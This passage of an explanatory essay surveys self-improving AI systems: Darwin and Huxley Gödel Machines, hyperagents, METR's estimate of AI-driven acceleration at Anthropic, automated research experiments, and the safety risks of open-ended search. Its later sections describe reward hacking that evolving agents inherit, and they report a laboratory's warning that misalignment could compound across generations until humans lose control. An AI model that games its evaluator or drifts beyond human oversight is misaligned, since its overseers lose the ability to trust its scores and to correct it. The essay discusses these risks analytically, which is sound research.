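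Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. In one version, the first agent did all the rewriting, so better agents never edited anything. Scores rose at first, but the gains quickly tapered off. This is the best evidence in the study that the later agents were better at improving agents as well as at programming.

Another version had no archive and always rewrote the latest agent that could still edit code, so one bad change made every later improvement harder. This is a weak comparison, because that version builds on the latest agent even when an earlier one was better. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a search that always rewrote the best agent so far, which would avoid this problem without a diverse archive. The winning agent's ancestry is better evidence for the archive, though it is only one family tree. It includes two agents, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored below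 their own parents and that a search for the highest score would probably have dropped.

The improvements carried over to other models and tasks:

| Test | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, with the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

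So at least some of the agents' improvements transferred to other models and benchmarks. The gain that transferred from Polyglot to SWE-bench was small, though. Each run on SWE-bench also took about two weeks and many paid model calls.

Researchers have since disputed how well SWE-bench scores measure coding ability. Zhang and colleagues thought models had probably seen the benchmark in training. The first and last agents ran on the same model, so memory alone can't explain the rise in scores, but part of it may have come from a better scaffold helping the model use what it remembered. Sakana AI's experience with such systems suggests that agents may also find shortcuts that raise their scores without making them better at the work. In this kind of search, a shortcut does more harm than one-off cheating because the agent's descendants inherit it.

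The Darwin Gödel Machine improved only its scaffold, not the model's parameters. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model to future work because it requires a lot of computation. A good scaffold helps a model use its existing abilities, but a newer model brings new ones. Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *The View from Nowhere*, tested an agent that had not evolved but ran on the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It solved 52.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, slightly more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent. The comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that a better model can improve performance as much as 80 rounds of self-rewriting.

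### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parent agents mainly by their own scores, but an agent that programs well may produce weak descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) instead judges an agent by its descendants' results as well as its own, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mendel Gödel Machine*.

Suppose agent A passed 6 of its 10 tests and its descendants passed 20 of 60, while agent B passed 4 of 10 and its descendants passed 36 of 60. A did better on its own tests, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually pick B because it combines each agent's results with those of its descendants. A's family passed 26 of 70 tests, or 37%, and B's passed 40 of 70, or 57%. The machine draws a random number for each agent from a range around its family's pass rate, then picks the agent with the highest number. The range is wider for families that have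 taken fewer tests, so they still have a chance of being picked.

The system also has to divide its budget between testing agents and making new ones. It makes a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to a power between 0 and 1, is at least as large as the number of agents. With a power of 0.6, for example, 200 tests allow about 24 agents.

Choosing agents by their descendants comes closer to choosing the best improver, and it uses the archive to find stepping stones whose value only became clear later. But a family's pass rate measures how good the descendants are, not how much they improved. A family in which every agent passes 50% of its tests hasn't improved, yet it would rank above one that rose from 20% to 40%.

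### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite its coding tools but not the step where it decides what an agent should change about itself, which people wrote for coding benchmarks. The design also depends on agents getting better at rewriting themselves as they get better at the tested task. That is reasonable to expect for coding, but an agent that got better at writing poetry wouldn't get better at editing its own code.

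In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to remove both limits. A hyperagent is a single program made up of a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including the meta agent itself. The language model, benchmark tasks and testing rules stay fixed, and in the main experiments so does the rule for choosing parents.

On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine had. The more interesting runs combined two tasks that require other skills. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper. The other was to write reward functions that teach a simulated four-legged robot to move. These are median scores from five runs on tasks that the agents had not practised:

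| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Hyperagents clearly beat the versions with a part missing. Their lead over the hand-adapted system could be due to chance, but even a tie would mean that the program had adapted itself to each new task, which researchers otherwise had to do by hand.

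The starting scores of zero make the progress look larger than it was. The first agent scored zero on paper decisions because its answers were in the wrong format, and a coin toss would have scored about 0.5, so most of the rise to 0.710 required only answering in a format the scoring program could read.

### Do better improvers stay better?

Zhang and colleagues then did the equivalent of giving the runner a beginner to coach. They took hyperagents from the earlier runs and gave them a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Each meta agent had 50 attempts to produce a better task agent and was not allowed to change itself, so any difference had to come from what it already knew about improving agents. The gain is the test score of the best new agent minus that of the agent it started from:

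| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| The task agent only | 0.100 |
| The meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing on the same test, so what they had learned about improvement did not transfer.

The transferred meta agents had added habits to their own code that would help with almost any task. Some had written a tracker that recorded scores across generations and checked whether they were rising. Some kept notes on earlier attempts. One wrote that one version judged papers most accurately but was too harsh, that another was more balanced but less accurate, and that it should combine the two.

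This is the clearest evidence so far that a system can learn to improve agents in a way that carries over to new work. But the starting agents again scored zero because their output was in the wrong format, so some of the 0.620 came from fixing that. When only the task agent transferred, the confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.560, which suggests that a single run can go from zero to above 0.5 once it gets the format right. The first meta agent usually failed to fix the format in 50 attempts, and the experienced ones usually succeeded. This shows a real difference in skill, but only at the easiest stage of the task.

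A longer test addressed compounding more directly by letting the meta agents keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds. Runs that started with transferred hyperagents improved faster at first and reached a median of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs that started from scratch. The difference was not statistically significant, even though the transferred hyperagents came from earlier runs of 100 rounds each.

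Zhang and colleagues point out that gains get harder to make near the top of a scale, so a small difference there can still matter. They also suggest that improvements can accumulate across runs. The results support that possibility, because a transferred meta agent improved on a grading program that people had designed, raising the score on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601. But the results don't show a ratio at or above 1, and Zhang and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

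Stronger evidence would come from freezing meta agents after 0, 50, 100 and 150 rounds of a long run, for example, and giving each the same new task and budget. If the meta agent from round 150 beat the one from round 100 by as much as the one from round 50 beat the one from round 0, the ability to improve would still be growing steadily. The starting agent should already produce valid answers, so that any gains reflect more than learning the answer format.

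Editable improvement procedures are older than language models. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could change and test its own problem-solving rules. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) reports that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed rules that led nowhere. Hyperagents don't need a person for this because they use benchmark scores to sort useful changes from useless ones. People chose the benchmark, though, and a hyperagent could become excellent at raising its scores without being able to choose what should be scored.

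In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) apply a similar design to optimisation algorithms. One agent edits the algorithm, and a second edits the first agent's instructions and its own. Yu and colleagues report that the resulting algorithms beat recent ones designed by people, but the scores measure the algorithms, so they don't show how much better the second agent became at editing instructions.

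### Better improvers that people designed

The Mendel Gödel Machine changes the evidence an agent sees before it rewrites itself. Its predecessors typically showed the agent one failed attempt at one task, which isn't enough to tell a general weakness from bad luck. Liu and colleagues also let an agent compare its own attempts at two different tasks, or see how an agent from another family handled a task the first agent had failed. If an agent failed two unrelated tasks because it stopped before checking its work, for instance, comparing the attempts would help it identify a fault worth fixing.

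With the same budget of 200 tests and 24 rewrites, and the same open model, the results were:

| Benchmark | First agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, agents evolved on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |

The five-point lead on SWE-bench amounts to three tasks, and Liu and colleagues could do only a few repeated runs. The lead on Polyglot is much larger. Gains on one benchmark may not carry over to another. In the last row, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent gained 27 points on the benchmark it evolved on but got slightly worse on a harder one.

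Yan and colleagues start from the observation that a population of agents can collectively solve more tasks than its best member. In one run of an earlier method, the difference was nine tasks out of 60. In their own method, population-centred evolution, a model compares how all the agents fared on a task and which earlier changes helped, then passes a summary to the agent about to be rewritten. Compared with the earlier method, this raised the score from 68.9% to 72.1% on SWE-bench and from 90.8% to 96.7% on Polyglot, while using 36% and 59% fewer tokens, respectively.

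Both methods get more improvement out of the same number of rounds, so they are better at improving agents in the sense that matters here. But researchers devised the comparisons and built them into the systems. The procedure for improving agents has also got much better since the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025, mostly because people kept redesigning it. The main exception is the trackers and notes that hyperagents wrote for themselves.

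Scores on the benchmarks are also approaching the maximum. In one Polyglot run, population-centred evolution produced an agent that solved all 60 practice tasks by the second generation. The run continued to the twentieth, but the score could not rise any further. Once a system reaches 100%, the test can't show whether further gains would have shrunk or grown.

### A laboratory as a self-improving system

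An AI company is also a system that improves itself, since its researchers use each model to help build the next, and here the model's parameters do change. The best outside study of this process is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a team spent 11 weeks at the company. The team reviewed benchmark results for released and unreleased models and data on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

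METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Lorica report how much the number depends on the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
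| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other laboratories | 1.4 times |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2. If the pace has risen only to 1.3, the same share would put AI's contribution at 0.24.

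The acceleration comes mostly from people using AI to help with research and engineering, not from open-ended search. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's staff told METR they use the models mainly as assistants and that fully autonomous contributions play a smaller part, although METR sees signs that this will soon change. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reads METR's report as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). People still choose most of the research directions, the job open-ended algorithms would have to take over.

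Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public numbers come from an index of tasks that are easy to check, so they may overstate progress on other tasks. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make recent growth look faster by comparison.

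Measures of individual productivity give much larger numbers. In informal polls in October, staff with access to Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, and an earlier review, METR (2026), criticised Anthropic for relying on a small and loosely worded staff survey. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, instead uses Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. A company also speeds up less than its programmers do when the work has to wait for experiments to finish.

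### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Research will keep accelerating only if each generation of models raises the pace again. If AI assistance doubled the speed of research once and later models added nothing further, progress would stay at the doubled pace.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 METR note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, introduces a paper that models whether AI could speed up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating. Suppose a doubling of AI capability makes research twice as fast, but the next doubling requires three times as much research. That doubling will take 1.5 times as long, so progress slows even though research is faster. If the next doubling requires only 1.5 times as much research, it takes three quarters of the time. As long as those proportions hold, each doubling takes less time than the last.

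There is some evidence for continuing feedback at Anthropic. METR found that AI's contribution had grown over time, and it saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in the finding about bottlenecks, because its understanding of them changed several times during the assessment. The blogger thezvi goes much further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saying that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He acknowledges that the public models alone could also fit another explanation, that Anthropic made one large jump and otherwise kept its old pace. His case against that explanation depends on the unreleased models.

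A few months of data from those models aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. If the jump was a one-off, Anthropic should still be progressing at about twice its old pace in late 2027. If the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself, the pace should be well above that by then, after allowing for any faster growth in computing power and staff.

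## Automated research with and without a score

METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace covers well-defined tasks, where a program or an answer key shows whether a model has succeeded. Research also requires choosing a question and judging whether the answer is good, and a system that did open-ended research on its own would have to do both. So far, automated research has made the most progress on problems where people choose the question and a program scores the answer.

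### Autoresearch

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which a coding agent tries to improve the training of a small language model on a single graphics processor. The online guide *Autoresearch* breaks it into five steps:

1. The agent reads a file of rules and constraints.
2. It proposes a change to the training script.
3. It runs the script for five minutes.
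4. It measures how well the new model predicts text it hasn't seen, in bits per byte. Lower is better.
5. If the number has fallen, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it undoes the change. Then it goes back to step 2.

This is a search that always rewrites the best program so far, with no archive to protect changes that pay off only later.

*An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* says the decision in step 5 can be trusted because the time and the measure are fixed. But luck still affects each measurement. Suppose the agent tries 100 changes that make no real difference. The first has a 1 in 2 chance of giving the best measurement so far, the second has a 1 in 3 chance, and so on, so the agent keeps about four useless changes on average. The stored record is then a lucky measurement, which a small but real improvement may fail to beat.

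### Recursive's three records

Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a larger version of this loop. The company's system runs many lines of research at once, remembers earlier experiments and combines promising branches. Before it accepts an improvement, it checks for reward hacking and chance variation. Recursive says the design draws on open-ended algorithms. In June 2026 it reported three records:

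| Benchmark | Goal | Earlier best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Lowest loss after five minutes of training | 0.9372 bits per byte | 0.9109 bits per byte |
| NanoGPT Speedrun | Shortest training time to a set loss | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Highest average score for 235 graphics-processor programs, where 1 is the estimated optimum | 0.699 | 0.754 |

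The earlier best in the first row came from a public project in which several dozen people and hundreds of their agents worked together on Karpathy's task. Recursive removed some minor reward hacks from that solution and averaged its results over ten runs. Recursive's own solution needed about 1.3 times less training to match the result of Karpathy's original overnight run. The speedrun record improved by less than 3%, and the gap to the optimum in the last row shrank by 18%.

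Karpathy's starting program was already well tuned, so Recursive also started from a plain one. The system lowered the plain program's score from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the public project's result. Recursive points out that its models' training data may already have included many public techniques, so the system didn't necessarily rediscover them. The best solutions combined many changes to the architecture, the optimiser and other parts.

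These are the company's own measurements, although it has released material from the runs for others to inspect. They also don't show how much the open-ended parts contributed. To measure that, Recursive would have to run the same models on the same budget without the branches. It chose these benchmarks partly because they have clear measures and little noise, and because it could protect their evaluators against reward hacking. In a talk with the same title, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) distinguishes truly self-improving research systems from short optimisation runs like autoresearch.

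Agents can also do well on scored problems that look more like ordinary research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

Even with a score, an agent still has to work out what to try next. In their study of stateless agents, Zhang and colleagues describe a group of agents that stopped improving a graphics-processor program after 231 million tokens. The agents kept declaring their solutions optimal while the run used up the rest of its billion tokens, and they used no tools in 98% of the last 1,500 sessions. This happened partly because each agent resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop. Zhang and colleagues' own system starts every session afresh and has a separate adviser that assigns experiments based on the recorded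 results. On a similar task, it matched the best rival's final result with 93% fewer tokens.

### The AI Scientist and peer review

Sakana AI and academic collaborators introduced The AI Scientist in 2024. It builds an archive of research ideas, as an open-ended search would, then writes code, runs experiments and analyses the data. It writes a paper about the results and has a language model review it. The second version, from 2025, no longer needs code templates and searches through a tree of possible experiments.

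No program can score a finished paper, so the developers submitted three papers from the second version for blind human review at a workshop of the 2025 ICLR conference, as *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recounts. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed in advance. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, a much lower bar than the main conference's. Another system, Zochi, got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL, a leading language-technology conference, although people helped prepare the manuscript and respond to reviewers.

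Kirgis and colleagues think such acceptances are weak evidence. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS machine learning conference had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. Sakana AI's team disclosed all three of its submissions, but even if each had only a 30% chance of acceptance, there was about a two-in-three chance that at least one would be accepted.

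### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues instead used what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the main question of a paper that was written but not yet public, and its authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the question.

There were two such papers, both submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. The first is about whether a language model's "persona" can be split into separate traits that researchers control by adjusting the model's weights. The second is about models that make predictions from tables of data. Its research question required a method to warn when such a model becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the correct answers.

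Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 for model calls and further credit for graphics processors. It could delegate work to other agents, search the web and have AI tools review its drafts. The researchers fixed one bug in the agent software and asked for a more readable final draft. Otherwise the agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing.

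The reviewers rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the human authors' first ideas, but dropped them too early. In the persona project, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It had 110 hours left before the original deadline but tried no others, and it ended up arguing that no alarm based on the model's inner workings could do better than ordinary methods. A reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

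The agents' own review tool never recommended accepting a draft, and it found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, though they needed better data or a different approach. So a model may be able to recognise poor research before it can do good research, which would help a search that has to filter its own results. But Kirgis and colleagues note that both papers were bad, so a tool that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

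Two questions are a very small sample. To check whether the model or its software had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol. This agent found a real dataset to work with, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and otherwise failed in similar ways.

The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. One member of the core team that ran the study had co-written the second original paper. Some of the team are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon, which the team discloses as a possible bias. Its precautions included improving the agent software after trial runs and releasing the reviews for both papers. The team surveyed 12 collaborators beforehand, and their median estimate was a 30% chance of a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance.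 Most of those who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors, but the agents didn't.

The study did not compare the agents with a human working on the same budget. A good researcher with six days and an unfamiliar question might also have written a poor paper. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped the agents, because the agents used so little of the time they had, but we still don't know how well a person would have done.

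### Measuring experimental judgement

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares models and people on the same budget. It divides research taste into choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and measures only the last two. The benchmark has eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The tasks are secret, so models can't have seen the answers.

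The model under test decides which experiments to run and describes them in words. A second model, always Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. This separates judgement from programming skill. After each attempt, the first model receives a score on one set of data, but its final result comes from another set that it never sees. Each run can use up to 40 hours on one H100 graphics processor.

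Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same tasks under the same limits, at least two per task, and used the best attempt on each task as the human baseline. The main measure compares how much computing the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's computing hours / model's computing hours

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model ends with a worse score than the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score. For example, if the expert reached that score after 10 hours and the model used all 40, the multiplier is 0.25.

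The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost an average of $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for the experts. Multipliers of leading models have doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results, regardless of speed, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Much of the recent progress is therefore in reaching a given result with less computing.

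The experts were still better at telling whether an improvement was real. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check an improvement.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model search the literature to see how new the submissions were. None of the models' 540 final submissions had a major component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The experts' submissions had no such components either. About 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% changed one of those parts. The tasks evidently don't require much invention, so the results can't show whether models are capable of it or whether people are better at it.

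### Why the two results can both hold

The shadow evaluations used Opus 4.8, which is older than Opus 5.5, but this probably doesn't explain the different results. On TasteVal, Opus 4.8 was roughly level with the best experts, with a multiplier of 0.84 (interval 0.45 to 1.78), and it did about as well when it also wrote its own code. So it could choose experiments well when each one got a score, but it failed to answer either open question.

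The missing score is a likely reason, and Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this idea. On four tasks, they hid the scoring method and the data used to measure progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score, so these figures don't show how the models compare with people when neither has a score.

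Without a score, the models made their own tests. Opus 4.5 mostly built its tests from its training data, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly. The agents in the shadow evaluations similarly drew conclusions from small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. If a researcher's test is bad, good judgement about which experiment to run next only improves results on the bad test.

Even the harder version of TasteVal had a hidden score, and the model knew roughly what it measured. In the shadow evaluations, agents had to produce a contribution that experts would find worth publishing. An agent could answer the question correctly and still fail because the answer was already known or too narrow to matter. The results are therefore compatible. Someone would need to give experts and agents the same open questions, with the same time and money, to find out how much of the difference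 comes from the missing score.

All three of Recursive's records are gains in efficiency, which is easy to measure. AI as Normal Technology notes that companies already use agents to improve it. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that efficiency gains are enough for broad self-improvement. They add that even if agents get better at open-ended research, new bottlenecks may appear, because some become visible only after others are removed. For example, few people saw how important good practice environments for reinforcement learning would be until those environments turned out to be useful.

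When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the estimated chance that improving research taste alone would make progress keep accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that models are getting better at choosing problems as fast as at designing experiments, an assumption TasteVal doesn't test.

### Testing the choice of question

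People supplied the questions in both studies. In the closest tests of how well models choose questions, models judge research that others have proposed or done. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* ranks papers from early 2024 by how fast they gained citations, which favours methods that many researchers can reuse quickly.

Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE, in which models predict which of several proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and the benchmark includes only comparisons on which the researchers largely agreed. Fable 5 did slightly better than chance, and no other leading model clearly did. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the researchers had discussed and adjusted their ratings, which the models could not do. A reply confirmed this and added that the researchers had agreed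 no more than chance before the discussion. The benchmark may therefore partly measure a consensus that this particular group formed through discussion.

These tests also measure only opinions or citations. The Ideation-Execution Gap study of 2025 went further by having experts carry out ideas from people and from models, then scoring the ideas again. A study of question choice could extend this approach by having experts and models each propose questions in the same field, which an editor would rewrite in the same style. Research teams would then work on the questions without knowing where they came from, with the same budget for each. A third set, picked at random from a list of feasible questions, would show whether careful choice helps at all.

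Reviewers should rate every question before the work begins, but the ratings shouldn't decide which questions researchers pursue, as with ratings of artifacts in an archive. After a few years, other experts would judge what each project had found and whether later work depended on it.

Such a study would have to be large because few questions lead to anything important. If 10% of the experts' questions did and 5% of the models', researchers would need about 430 questions from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $3,000 per project, the allowance for model calls in the shadow evaluations, the study would cost about $2.6 million, excluding staff and graphics processors. Agents could do the work far more cheaply, at TasteVal's average of $282 per run, but only on questions with a clear test. On other questions, a failure might mean only that the agent had given up after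 five hours.

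## Whether an open-ended system can be kept safe and understandable

When people choose the research questions, they can decline to ask dangerous ones. A system that chose its own questions and judged its own answers would remove that check, so some researchers, including some who helped develop the open-ended approach, think it is dangerous because it might work. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) set out the problem a year after Clune proposed AI-generating algorithms.

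### Control and creativity

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish between what the designers want, what the search selects for, and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary machine learning the first two are usually close, since someone who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy. In an open-ended search, the selection rule is only a guess about which conditions will lead to good results. Biological evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not directly for intelligence. It produced intelligent people, but they also do things that can work against survival and reproduction, such as eating too much sugar and using birth control.

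Designing such a search is therefore more like regulating an economy than engineering a product. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, so they discover a lot, possibly including new weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what they may study and share, which is safer but probably much slower. An open-ended search involves the same trade-off between safety and discovery. Designers who could list every acceptable result in advance would hardly need the search, but without such a list it may find something they would have forbidden.

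This rules out complete specification, but some control is still possible. Nobody can predict AlphaGo's next surprising move, but it will be a move on the board. Similarly, a search can make unpredictable discoveries and still have limited means of affecting the world.

People have had mixed results in trying to control what evolution has made. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without solving the problem they were brought in for. Ecoffet and colleagues say they can make few recommendations with confidence about keeping open-ended AI safe.

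### How a search inherits an exploit

A search can find a way to cheat its evaluator even if no agent intends to cheat. If one variant in 100,000 exploits a flaw in the evaluator by accident, a search that tries 100,000 variants has a 63% chance of finding such a variant, and one that tries a million is almost certain to. The exploit raises the variant's score, so the search picks that variant as a parent more often. Its descendants inherit the exploit, and later mutations can make it more effective.

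Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt, so it punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt forever. In an evolving population, this could start with a bag that leaks slightly. The leaky vacuum would outscore those with intact bags, and its descendants could evolve bigger holes. Some of Sakana AI's self-modifying agents found similar shortcuts.

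If the evaluator is fixed, people can at least find and close the gap between what it measures and what they meant. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), the law and computer science professor Jonathan Zittrain points out that people might also ask each new AI to refine the definition of "better". An error in one generation's definition could then affect how it judges the next. If each generation lost 1% of what remained of people's original meaning, and nothing corrected the losses, about 37% would remain after 100 generations.

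National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* reports a similar warning from an AI laboratory that misalignment could compound from one generation to the next until humans lose control. This is a forecast, and no one has measured the effect. The hyperagents described earlier, for example, couldn't change their benchmark tasks or testing rules.

### Five kinds of risk

Hughes and colleagues think that researchers should work on safety and open-endedness together, because the right safeguards may depend on how the system works. They discuss five risks:

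- **Harmful creations.** New knowledge can have both good and bad uses, and the danger grows if the system can act on its discoveries immediately.
- **Artifacts that people don't understand.** As artifacts get more complex, people become less able to supervise the system that makes them.
- **Difficulty of steering.** People may understand the artifacts and still have no clear objective to adjust. The system also has to tell them when it finds something unexpected and important.
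- **Society's adaptation.** Governments and markets may have to respond quickly to inventions that nobody anticipated. If they act too early, they know too little, but if they wait, a harmful technology may already be entrenched.
- **Effects of the whole system.** Parts that are safe alone may cause harm together. Two open-ended systems could even interact in a way that stops both from discovering anything new.

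Some of these problems also make it harder to build a useful system. A search across all of mathematics might produce mostly obscure theorems, and steering it away from them would make it more useful whether or not they were dangerous. But a system can be dangerous even if it is easy to steer and useful to its user, for example if it reliably designs potent toxins for someone who wants to hurt people.

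### Does the definition give a reason to keep systems understandable?

By Hughes and colleagues' definition, a system stops being open-ended for people when they can no longer understand it, so developers who want open-ended systems would have to keep those systems understandable.

The definition of open-endedness alone gives developers little reason to keep a system understandable. A company whose system finds profitable drugs by methods people can't understand loses nothing when the system stops counting as open-ended for humans.

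Developers have a practical reason to make a system understandable when people need to understand its results to use them. Mathematicians can't build much on a proof that none of them can follow, and an engineer may need to know why a design works before changing it. This reason is weakest where a reliable test can replace understanding. A company can run a faster program without knowing why it is faster, as long as its output is correct. Unfortunately, automated search also works best on problems with reliable tests, so developers may have the least practical reason to make the most successful systems understandable.

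A system can also be learnable without being safe. The definition only requires an observer's predictions to keep improving. If each new design reduced an engineer's prediction error by 1%, the system could count as learnable even though she still missed a dangerous flaw. If her loss measured only the design's speed, she could predict that speed perfectly and know nothing about the flaw. A system that taught people to make ever more dangerous pathogens would also be learnable.

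The definition is more useful as a warning sign. Developers could regularly ask people to predict the system's next artifacts, including their side effects, and slow the search when the predictions stop improving. This would show when people were losing track of the system, but the developers would still need some other reason to slow down.

### Safety tests that expire

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, adopt the same definition and argue that no single test can establish that an open-ended system is safe. Let h(A) be the harm that an artifact A would cause, and Mₜ what an observer has learned by time t. The estimated risk is the expected harm:

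Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ]

An artifact is acceptably safe if its estimated risk is no higher than some limit ε. Certifying a whole search because one artifact meets the limit fails if a later artifact exceeds it. For example, suppose ε is 1 and a search for new molecules produces a thousand with an estimated risk of 0.2 each. Approving the whole search would be a mistake if molecule 5,000 has an estimated risk of 3.

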